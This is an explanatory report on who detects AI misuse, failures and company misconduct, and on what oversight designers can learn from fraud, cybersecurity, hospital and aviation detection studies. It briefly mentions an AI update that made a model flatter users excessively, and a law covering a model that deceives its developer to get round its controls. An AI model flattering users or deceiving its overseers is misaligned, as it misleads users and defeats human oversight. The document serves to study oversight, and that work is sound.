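# Who discovers AI misuse and failures, and what that means for oversight

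## What counts as discovering an AI misuse or failure

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do harm, the systems go wrong by accident, and the companies that build or run them sometimes hide what has happened. Somebody has to notice these problems before anyone can respond. AI companies watch for abuse of their own products, but academics, security firms, customers, journalists, police and the companies' own staff also find problems, and often the person who notices has no power to act. People who design oversight need to know who finds which problems so that they can sensibly decide whom to fund, whom to give access to company records and whom to protect by law.

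In an Australian case from 2025, a different party took almost every step from noticing the errors to correcting them. The consulting firm Deloitte had reviewed the computer system behind automated penalties in Australia's welfare system. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read the published review and noticed that it attributed to a professor at his university a book that, as far as he knew, she had never written. Rudge alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review broke the story (Associated Press, 2025). According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), the government department that had commissioned the review then pressed Deloitte for an explanation, and Deloitte corrected the text and agreed to refund part of its fee. Deloitte's staff had checked the AI output before delivery. They corrected some errors but missed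 others, according to a letter from the firm that the Department of Finance later released.

### From event to action

A case can pass through six stages. The table sets them against the Deloitte review.

| Stage | What happens | The Deloitte review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The misuse or failure takes place | Deloitte issues a report with invented sources, dated 4 July |
| Detection | Some person or system first notices signs of it | Rudge spots a book that does not exist, by 22 August |
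| Attribution | Someone establishes that an AI system played a part | Rudge suspects AI at once; Deloitte confirms it in writing on 2 September |
| Recording | Someone enters the case in a log, file or database | Editors of a public database list it under the date 22 August |
| Disclosure | The finding reaches people outside the organisation that holds it | The Australian Financial Review publishes on 22 August |
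| Action | Someone with power over the system or its operator responds | The department asks for its last payment back on 8 September; Deloitte sends a corrected version on 26 September |

Rudge was the first detector, meaning the party that noticed a case before anyone else, whether or not it told anyone. Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance, however, starts its account of how the errors came to light with the newspaper's enquiry, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1193* credits "Australian academics". Someone counting who discovers AI failures could therefore attribute this one to journalists or to outside experts, depending on which document they used.

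The stages also do not always come in the table's order. The newspaper published its suspicion of AI use eleven days before Deloitte confirmed that use in writing. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, of "the nature and cause of the errors". The client disputed this. In correspondence it released, a deputy secretary wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations and had never blamed generative AI. The client therefore learned on 22 August that the report was faulty but, by its own account, got no confirmation of an AI failure from Deloitte until some time in September.

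Even the company that built an AI system may be unable to determine what caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined badly. People outside the company have less information. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the database's records that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. The database's entry on the Deloitte review lists the system only as "large language models", although Deloitte's letter names the products its staff had used.

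Public recording mostly happens in AI incident databases, which are collections of reported AI harms and near-harms that editors build largely from news stories. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how one of them works. Anyone can submit a published source. An editor decides whether it describes a new event or adds to one already on file, gives each new event a number, and writes a short neutral summary. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors should date an entry by the day of the harmful event and use the day of the first public report only as a fallback. The Deloitte entry uses the date of the first newspaper story, so a reader cannot tell from it how long the errors went unnoticed.

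A near-harm enters the database only if something outside the system prevented the damage. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. By the same reasoning, an abusive request that a developer's filter blocks would normally leave no entry. Errors that stay inside testing are also presumed not to count. Much of what developers and outside testers catch early therefore never becomes an "incident". Separately, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts mix how often harm occurs with how often anyone notices and reports it.

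Other bodies use different definitions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development requires actual harm, and the European Union's AI Act mostly does too. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, also covers some cases in which no one has been hurt. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise includes near misses. The wider definitions are better for studying who discovers problems, because they include problems discovered before they cause harm.

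A company can also disclose a case to the police, a regulator or one client without telling the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that European and Californian rules require companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities but do not require anyone to publish the reports, so officials can learn of a case and act on it while the public hears nothing. Deloitte confirmed the role of AI to the Department of Finance, but did not answer when the Associated Press asked five weeks later whether AI had produced the errors. A company may also disclose one use of AI and leave out another. In its covering letter for the corrected report, Deloitte listed an added note about an AI tool that the department had approved for analysing computer code. The citation errors had come from a separate use of AI, to format references.

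### Misuse, failure and misconduct

Who has the evidence, and who would rather nobody saw it, depends on what kind of wrong has occurred.

Customer misuse is harmful use of an AI system by its users that breaks the developer's rules, such as a criminal having a chatbot write malicious code. Victims see the consequences, but the conversations are stored on the developer's servers. The customer has good reason to hide the misuse, but the developer usually gains by finding it, because it can close the account, improve its defences and show governments that it is vigilant, while the customer takes the blame. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, disrupted spies, fraudsters and propagandists among its own users. Anthropic says it published the report because it has a responsibility to disclose such abuse.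 It chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like or how much of it the company misses. Outsiders also find customer misuse. Claims Journal (2026) reported that, after breaches of Mexican government systems, OpenAI banned the accounts involved and thanked a security firm for contacting it.

In a system failure, an AI system behaves in a harmful or unintended way that nobody asked for. Whoever receives the output can see that it is wrong if they know enough, as Rudge did, but explaining why it went wrong takes other evidence. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web or running code) causes harm, Ezell and colleagues say investigators need logs of its activity, documentation of how its makers built and instructed it, and details of the tools it used. The logs may include the agent's chain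 of thought, the working it writes out before it acts. Developers, who build or supply the system, and deployers, who put it to use (as Deloitte did with models from OpenAI), hold nearly all of this evidence. Public databases depend on voluntary disclosure and usually lack it.

More people have a motive to keep quiet about a failure than about misuse. The developer has a product to sell, the deployer has clients, and the client may be embarrassed at having accepted bad work. The Australian department wrote to Deloitte that the errors created reputational risk for both of them, but it still pursued the matter. People harmed by a failure generally want to speak, but they may not know that an AI system was involved. Yet for some failures they are the only possible source. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, and that when the effects are spread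 thinly over many people, the developer and deployer may both be unable to detect them.

Company misconduct is wrongdoing or concealment by the organisation that builds or deploys the AI system. It might hide a worrying test result, mislead a regulator or overrule staff who raise an alarm. The evidence is in internal messages, meeting notes and what employees remember, and the organisation controls most of it and has the most to lose if it comes out. Incident databases are a poor place to look for such cases. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors sort events into misuse, failure and security breaches, and tell them not to list an event merely because an AI company was involved. Concealment that has not yet led to harm through an AI system would probably have no entry.

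A case can move from one category to another as more facts emerge. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged a British Columbia user's ChatGPT account for activity connected with violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police because, as The Standard reports, it saw no "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then went to the Canadian police, and the Wall Street Journal was the first to report that the company had flagged the account months earlier and that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. Within the company, detection and a first action had come quickly, but disclosure came some eight months later, after the deaths. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) quotes a letter in which an OpenAI vice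 president wrote that under its revised rules the company would refer such an account to the police.

Until then, this was a case of customer misuse that OpenAI had caught and, in its critics' view, handled badly. The lawsuits that followed make a more serious allegation, that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued, and its attorney general says the company refused to give the province the user's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Even without a court finding on the allegations, OpenAI's position has changed, because an opponent in court now wants records from the account it caught in 2025. A developer's willingness to disclose misuse by its customers is therefore weak evidence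 that it would disclose its own failures.

### Detection channels

A detection channel is a route by which cases come to be noticed. Six of them cover most of what follows:

- Internal monitoring is the developer's own checking of usage, logs and model behaviour, with automated filters doing the first pass and people reviewing some of what the filters flag.
- Outside researchers, among them academics, security firms and independent testers, probe AI systems or examine their output without working for the company.
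- Users and victims notice what a system did for them or to them.
- Journalists follow up tips, as the Australian Financial Review did with Rudge's, and sometimes dig out cases of their own.
- Public authorities such as regulators, police and courts receive complaints and official reports, and some can compel a company to hand over documents.
- Employees see decisions and arguments that leave no trace in a usage log.

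A whistleblower is an employee who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblowing can be hard to separate from internal monitoring, because some employees review suspicious accounts as part of their job. The OpenAI staff who debated the Tumbler Ridge account, for example, were working on an alert from the company's own detection systems. If one of them had gone to the police after the company decided not to, that would have been whistleblowing, but the detection would still count as internal monitoring.

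## Who detects corporate fraud

After a company misleads its investors, researchers can often use the resulting lawsuits and press coverage to identify who first exposed the fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) did this for large American companies accused of fraud between 1996 and 2004. The three finance professors were reacting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act expanded auditors' duties and increased funding for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The professors thought Congress had moved so fast that nobody had checked who actually brings frauds to light.

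### Tracing each case to its first detector

Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. They kept only those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501, because lawyers sue so reliably when a large company's share price drops that an important fraud is unlikely to escape a suit. The bigger danger is counting suits without merit, so they dropped cases that judges had dismissed and cases that settled for less than $3 million. They also dropped a few special types of case, and 14 in which the company seemed to have paid just to end the bad publicity. The remaining 216 cases are alleged frauds, because no court ruled on whether anyone had meant to deceive. Companies settle before a ruling because executives' insurance does not cover them if a court finds fraud.

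For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles, looking for "the initial force that starts the landslide". This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings. They credited the media only if the story cited no other source, named or unnamed, for its information. A law student and at least one of the researchers coded every case independently, and a year later the researchers coded them all again without looking at the first results. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates they picked, which suggests that they had usually found when the market learned something new.

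Employees and short sellers were still hard to identify as detectors. An employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator, in which case the study undercounts employees. Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, also prefer to stay hidden, because companies may sue them or cut them off from information. The study therefore reassigned a case to short sellers if bets against the company had risen far above their normal level in the three months before the news broke. Only five cases had visible short sellers, and this test added 17, ten of which had first been credited to the company itself. Heavy betting shows that somebody suspected trouble, but it is weaker evidence that the same person exposed it.

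Naming a single first detector also simplifies how fraud comes to light. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) used 1,099 hand-collected SEC enforcement cases to look for biases in four popular databases. It describes misconduct as reaching investors through "a complex sequence of information events".

### Who exposed the frauds

In 64 of the 216 cases (30%), the company's own managers or board revealed the problem, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues left these out of most of their analysis. Boards probably stop many frauds before the public hears of them, so the public cases are weak evidence of how well internal controls work. The table covers the other 152 cases. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

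| First detector | Cases | Share | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
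| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds revealed by someone other than management or the board, as many as auditors and the SEC combined. Their share of all 216 cases was 12%. Banks and stock exchanges exposed none. Industry regulators, such as those for drugs, aviation and energy, came across financial fraud while doing other work.

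The figures in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2007 draft are slightly different: employees 19%, industry regulators 16%, media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. That draft covered 230 cases, according to a 2007 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Employees have the largest share in both versions, and the auditors' share falls the most, from 14% to 10.5%.

### Access, reputation and money

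Theorists had expected fraud to be exposed by people with a legal duty or a financial stake: auditors and the SEC, law firms paid a share of the winnings, or investors and the analysts who advise them. These theories explained the results poorly, so Dyck and colleagues looked at how hard it is for different people to learn of a fraud and what they gain by exposing it.

Employees, analysts and industry regulators pick up much of the relevant information in their ordinary work. At Northeast Utilities, an employee discovered management misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. A short seller would have to study accounts and industry trends to suspect the same thing. NBER concludes that an official investigator starting from outside would find it very hard to detect fraud.

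To test this, the researchers compared the type of actor that exposed each case with the nine other types that might have exposed it. Types with money to gain were 23 percentage points more likely to be the detector, and those with a career to advance were 11.5 points more likely. Types without access to inside information were 15 points less likely, but this effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when larger frauds were given more weight. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the effort of finding information deters people mainly in smaller cases.

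This test is less informative than it looks because the paper assigned motives and access to whole groups. It counted all journalists as having careers to advance, and only short sellers and healthcare employees as having money to gain. With ten groups, the results partly repeat the table above. Better evidence comes from what happened to individual people and firms afterwards.

Auditors had little reason to expose fraud. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the account within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else exposed and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. The auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more new clients. Analysts who exposed fraud were no more likely to be promoted than colleagues covering the same company, though they were less likely to lose a top ranking within two years. Half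 of the analysts who exposed fraud had held such a ranking beforehand, compared with a tenth of their colleagues, so perhaps only established analysts could take the risk.

Journalists who exposed fraud did better in their careers than colleagues in similar posts. Of the 17 whose careers could be traced, three had a better job a year later and none had a worse one, while 10% of 154 colleagues had moved up and 12% had moved down. But journalists mostly pursued well-known companies, and they are unlikely to expose a technical violation at a small one. The media's share of cases rises from 13% to almost 24% when larger frauds are given more weight, and ten of the eleven stories that appeared in daily newspapers ran in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times.

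### What rewards did for employees

The strongest evidence on whether financial rewards lead employees to report fraud comes from an American law, the False Claims Act. Someone who reports fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf (a qui tam suit) and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees of healthcare companies can often use the law because those companies bill the government heavily, but most other employees cannot. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%), a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

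Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and the paper tested two of the other differences. Employees in regulated industries might feel a stronger duty to speak, but regulation in general made no measurable difference. Companies with fewer layers of management might let more employees see what executives do. The number of layers did seem to matter, since employees exposed fewer frauds in industries with more of them, but the healthcare effect remained after the paper controlled for this. Seven cases are still very few, and these tests cannot rule out every other peculiarity of the industry.

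Critics of rewards worry that they invite baseless claims. In the study's initial sample of lawsuits against large companies, 13 of 30 healthcare suits (43%) failed its tests for merit, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere, so the healthcare suits were if anything sounder. But these were shareholders' suits, which would not include an employee's baseless claim that never moved the share price, so the comparison answers only part of the worry. NBER also raises the objection that rewards might make colleagues distrust one another. The study reports no sign of this in industries where qui tam suits are common, but calls for research on it before the law is extended.

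Three settled qui tam suits brought the employees $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, although the paper lists the two smaller awards against the same man, Donald McLendon. The money took between five and ten years to arrive. Outside qui tam, the paper found hardly any financial benefit to whistleblowing. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew by betting against the shares and by offering information to a short seller, a newspaper, a lawyer and the government, but he got only a small consulting contract.

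Employees who spoke out usually suffered for it. The paper examines 27 employee cases, one more than in its main results. In ten, the employees kept their names out of the press. In 14 of the 17 cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important responsibilities. Jim Alderson, who received the $70 million, had moved between five towns in ten years. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would never again get a job in corporate America. These employees had decided that speaking out was worthwhile, so those who stayed silent might have faced worse consequences if they had spoken out.

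In about a third of the cases where the employee was named, the employee seems to have spoken up to avoid legal liability for the fraud. Nearly as many cases involved a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal. The study could not determine whether companies had fired those employees for complaining internally or whether the employees went public in revenge for losing their jobs.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened whistleblowers' protection against dismissal and required companies to provide a confidential way to report accounting concerns. Afterwards, employees' share of externally exposed frauds fell from 21 of 114 (18%) to 5 of 38 (13%). The study found no evidence that protection had encouraged people to come forward, and suggested that job security does little for employees whose colleagues shun them or whose company goes bankrupt. But five cases are too few to be conclusive, and when frauds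 are weighted by size, the employees' share rose from 15% to 24%.

The change for auditors was much larger, from 7 of 114 cases (6%) to 9 of 38 (24%). Auditors had new duties under the act and had just watched one of their biggest competitors collapse, but the study could not separate the two effects. The SEC's share doubled, from 5% to 10%. Officials and auditors can therefore find more fraud when they have stronger reasons to look, even if they found little before.

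Forbes (2020) reported on research which found that the SEC had asked a question directly related to the error in 34% of the cases where companies later corrected their accounts. This may be consistent with the SEC being the first to expose only a small share of large frauds, because the research counted accounting errors, which need not be frauds, and did not require the SEC to expose them first.

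### Fraud by a company's own staff

Fraud examiners have for three decades counted a different kind of case, occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves by misusing their employer's money or property, for instance by sending the employer false invoices. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical case lasted a year and cost $104,000.

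Tips revealed 43% of these frauds. Internal audit found 15% and management review 13%, and no other method accounted for more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employees' tips therefore revealed roughly a quarter of all cases. These shares have hardly changed. Tips accounted for 42% of cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* and 43% in its *Occupational Fraud 2024*, and employees supplied more than half of the tips in both reports.

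The next table combines the ACFE's figures on how long frauds lasted and how much they cost, grouped by how they were discovered. The loss figures cover less than half of the cases.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration | Median loss | Cases behind the loss figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months | $66,000 | 34 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months | $138,000 | 50 |
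| Account reconciliation | 8 months | $163,000 | 77 |
| Management review | 12 months | $93,000 | 145 |
| Tip | 12 months | $138,000 | 341 |
| Internal audit | 12 months | $138,000 | 162 |
| Document examination | 12 months | $133,000 | 81 |
| By accident | 12 months | $135,000 | 69 |
| Confession | 14 months | $125,000 | 16 |
| External audit | 18 months | $334,000 | 37 |
| Notification by the police | 24 months | $500,000 | 32 |

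Small differences in median loss between these methods mean little, because another chart in the ACFE's report gives different figures for several of them. The durations show a clearer pattern. Routine checks caught frauds within six to eight months, while frauds that the police reported to the employer had run for two years. Automated monitoring was fast but found few of the cases. The ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster. Some of that difference probably reflects the kinds of fraud involved, because automated checks catch schemes that leave obvious traces in the records, while schemes that leave none may continue until the police happen to find them.

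Organisations with formal reporting channels, such as a hotline or web form, had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to detect a fraud. Those without had a median loss of $150,000 and took 17 months. The comparison in ACFE's 2022 edition was similar, at $100,000 and 12 months with formal channels and $200,000 and 18 months without. An organisation that sets up a hotline may well have better auditors and accounts too, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the hotline. Some people also reported outside the formal channels, and the largest group of them, 32%, went to their direct supervisor.

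### Why the two studies differ

Dyck and colleagues studied fraud by companies against investors, while the ACFE studies fraud by employees against their employers. An employer that is the victim wants to know about the fraud and can pay for auditors and hotlines, and an employee who reports a colleague for stealing is usually helping management. When the company itself is deceiving investors, a report to management may go straight to the people responsible.

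An average over all 2,402 ACFE cases mainly describes theft and corruption, much of it by people with a boss who would want to stop them. Frauds by ordinary employees had a median duration of 8 months and a median loss of $50,000, compared with 23 months and $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives. False financial statements, the category closest to what Dyck and colleagues studied, made up only 6% of cases and typically went on for two years.

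The two studies also draw on different records. The ACFE's cases come from certified fraud examiners who choose to contribute them, so they leave out frauds that never reached such an examiner. The United States and Canada accounted for 43% of the cases. The collection does include many frauds that the public never heard about, whereas Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that had become public. In the ACFE's cases, organisations told the media about 1% and referred 54% to the police, down from 69% in 2008 according to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks*. Of the organisations that did not go to the police, 35% said they feared bad publicity.

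The tip figures therefore do not apply to every type of AI case. A developer looking for customer misuse roughly resembles the employers in the ACFE's cases, since it wants to find the culprit and controls the records. A developer that hides a dangerous test result is closer to the companies that deceived their investors, and its own hotline would be a doubtful safeguard.

### How much fraud goes undetected

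Neither of these studies can count the frauds that nobody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the aftermath of the Enron scandal to estimate their number. Arthur Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. When the scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and soon had to find new auditors, who were afraid of inheriting another Enron. Journalists and short sellers also investigated these companies. If this scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the number of additional cases shows how much fraud people normally miss.

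The reasoning starts from a basic rule of probability:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) ÷ P(caught | fraud)

The share of companies committing fraud equals the share that commit fraud and get caught, divided by the chance that a fraud comes to light, known as the detection likelihood. The share caught can be observed, but nobody can observe the detection likelihood directly.

To estimate it, they compared former Andersen clients with other companies. In each group, the rate of exposed fraud equals the rate of fraud multiplied by the chance of catching it. The authors assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups before the scandal, so the fraud rates cancel when one divides one group's figure by the other's. They also assumed that the intense scrutiny caught every fraud among the former Andersen clients, which makes the chance of catching it there equal to one. That leaves:

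P(caught | fraud) = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It included only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so it could not have deterred anyone from starting these frauds.

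The largest numbers come from corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors. The published totals and ratio imply that about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to make such a correction, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34, so only about a third of such misreporting would have been discovered in normal times. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.47 for shareholder fraud suits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases.

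New auditors are good at finding false accounts but would rarely discover something like a secret price-fixing agreement. The study's best estimate of the share of fraud that comes out therefore uses the two measures closest to auditors' work, corrections and auditor-detected fraud. That estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. Dividing this by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it came out, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

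### Objections to the estimate

The method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had already been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were significantly worse. Earlier researchers had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but leaving out Texas barely changed the results. Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention to Andersen's former clients should have faded. The two groups then had similar rates of exposed misconduct, as expected if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

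The ratio for auditor-detected fraud depends heavily on which industries are included. Andersen had an unusually large number of clients in communications and transport. Without those companies, the ratio doubles from 0.29 to 0.59 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from one, the value that would mean that nothing was hidden. This measure rests on only 21 frauds, about seven of them at former Andersen clients, so a few cases can change it substantially. The ratio for corrected accounts is more reliable. It rises only from 0.34 to 0.36 without the same companies, and it stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region is excluded.

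The method assumes that scrutiny caught every fraud, which is surely false, as the paper acknowledges. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. Enron also made auditors and regulators more suspicious of all companies, which narrowed the gap between Andersen's former clients and the rest. Both problems make the method understate hidden fraud, so the paper treats one-third as the most that is normally detected.

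The estimated detection rate could also be too low, because some of the extra cases at former Andersen clients may not have been fraud. Frightened auditors may have demanded corrections they would otherwise have thought unnecessary, and suspicious investors may have sued over honest mistakes. Settlements don't establish guilt or intent, so they can't show which cases were fraud.

Other estimates vary widely. In a 2014 draft of the same study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, trained statistical models on past enforcement cases and estimated that 22.3% of listed companies were misrepresenting their finances. Their figure covers conduct that regulators could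 punish, which is a looser standard than a fraud suit settled for millions. Dyck and colleagues also discuss a rival model in which accounting manipulation has a 6% chance of being detected. The estimates depend heavily on what counts as fraud, but all of these researchers conclude that much of it goes undetected.

Employees exposed 12% of the known cases in the table of first detectors. If only a third of all frauds become known, as estimated, employees exposed about 4% of the total, assuming both figures apply to the same kinds of fraud. Yet Dyck and colleagues think few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. So in most undetected cases, somebody inside the company probably knew and either said nothing or told someone who did not act.

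## Who detects safety failures in other industries

An intrusion into a computer network or a wrong dose of medicine, unlike a fraud, can go unnoticed by everyone in the organisation. Security firms and government inspectors have measured how often such problems are found in computer security and medicine, and who finds them. Aviation has run two detection channels in parallel for decades. In car emissions, outside researchers caught a company cheating on its official tests.

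### Intrusions into computer networks

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates computer break-ins for the organisations affected and records how each one first learned of the break-in. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

| How the victim found out | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
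| Its own staff or systems noticed | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party told it | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers told it | 14% | 14% | 44% |

The figure in the last row is so large for ransomware because criminals who lock a victim's files have to announce themselves to get paid. Attackers in the other cases mostly want to stay hidden.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the rise from 43% to 52% to organisations seeing more of what happens on their own networks. That is plausible, but the attackers also changed. Financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% of those Mandiant observed, and espionage groups doubled their share to 16%. Mandiant also sees only some intrusions. Victims whose own staff quickly remove an intruder may never call in an outside firm, so the figures probably understate how often organisations detect intrusions themselves. The figures also omit intrusions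 that nobody has found, which biases them in the opposite direction.

Cyberattack victims who found the intruder themselves did so after a median of 9 days, compared with 25 days for those told by an outside party, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). The gap was also 16 days in 2024, when the medians were 10 and 26 days, according to Google Cloud. The median that year was 5 days for victims contacted by the attackers.

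Outsiders find the intrusions that the victim's own alarms missed, and those were always going to run longer. If the alarms catch an intrusion on the second day, an outsider cannot discover it on the twenty-fifth. The 16-day difference therefore does not show that internal monitoring is faster at the same job. Outsiders are valuable because they can see evidence that the victim cannot. For example, the police may find a victim's stolen files on a criminal's server when nothing on the victim's network looks amiss.

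Computer intrusions are now detected much faster than they were a decade ago. SecurityWeek puts the median time an intruder goes unnoticed at 146 days in 2015 and 14 days in 2025. But spies and North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Some intruders now hide in routers and similar equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a tool used for this, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they had lost the record of how the intruder got in by the time anyone noticed.

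Victims are good at finding intruders where they have sensors and keep the data, and they are highly motivated to find them. Attackers have responded by moving to places without sensors.

### Harm to hospital patients

Hospitals ask their staff to report things that go wrong. Finding out how much these reports miss requires counting the harm independently, which the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done twice.

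Nurses and doctors reviewed the medical records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. A quarter of the patients, who had all left hospital in October 2018, had suffered harm, as HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reported in 2022. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured the events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports 299 harm events among 770 patients, 266 of which were included in the survey of hospitals. Hospitals had missed 49% of those 266 events and had definitely captured 94, or about 35%. For the other 16%, it was unclear whether they had captured the event.

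The earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that these systems captured only 14% of patient harm events. The newer study found a higher share, but it also counted events picked up by other surveillance systems, so staff may not be reporting much more than they used to.

In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, many hospitals said events went unrecorded because staff had not considered them harm or because recording them was not standard practice. In the earlier study, staff had not seen 61% of the events as something to report. Promising these nurses and doctors immunity from punishment would have changed little. They needed a broader definition of harm, and the inspector general recommended that federal agencies agree on one.

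Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but they reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fifteen is a small number, but it shows that a legal duty to report does not ensure that hospitals do so.

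Reviewing records can find only harm that left some trace in the notes, and it is too slow to serve as a warning system. The inspector general published the results for October 2018 in 2022, and did not publish what the hospitals had missed until 2025. But a review can measure how much the warning systems miss, which Mandiant's figures cannot do.

### Pilots' reports and flight recorders

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misread the chart for their approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had had the same trouble with the same chart and survived. They reported it through a scheme that United had just set up, and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

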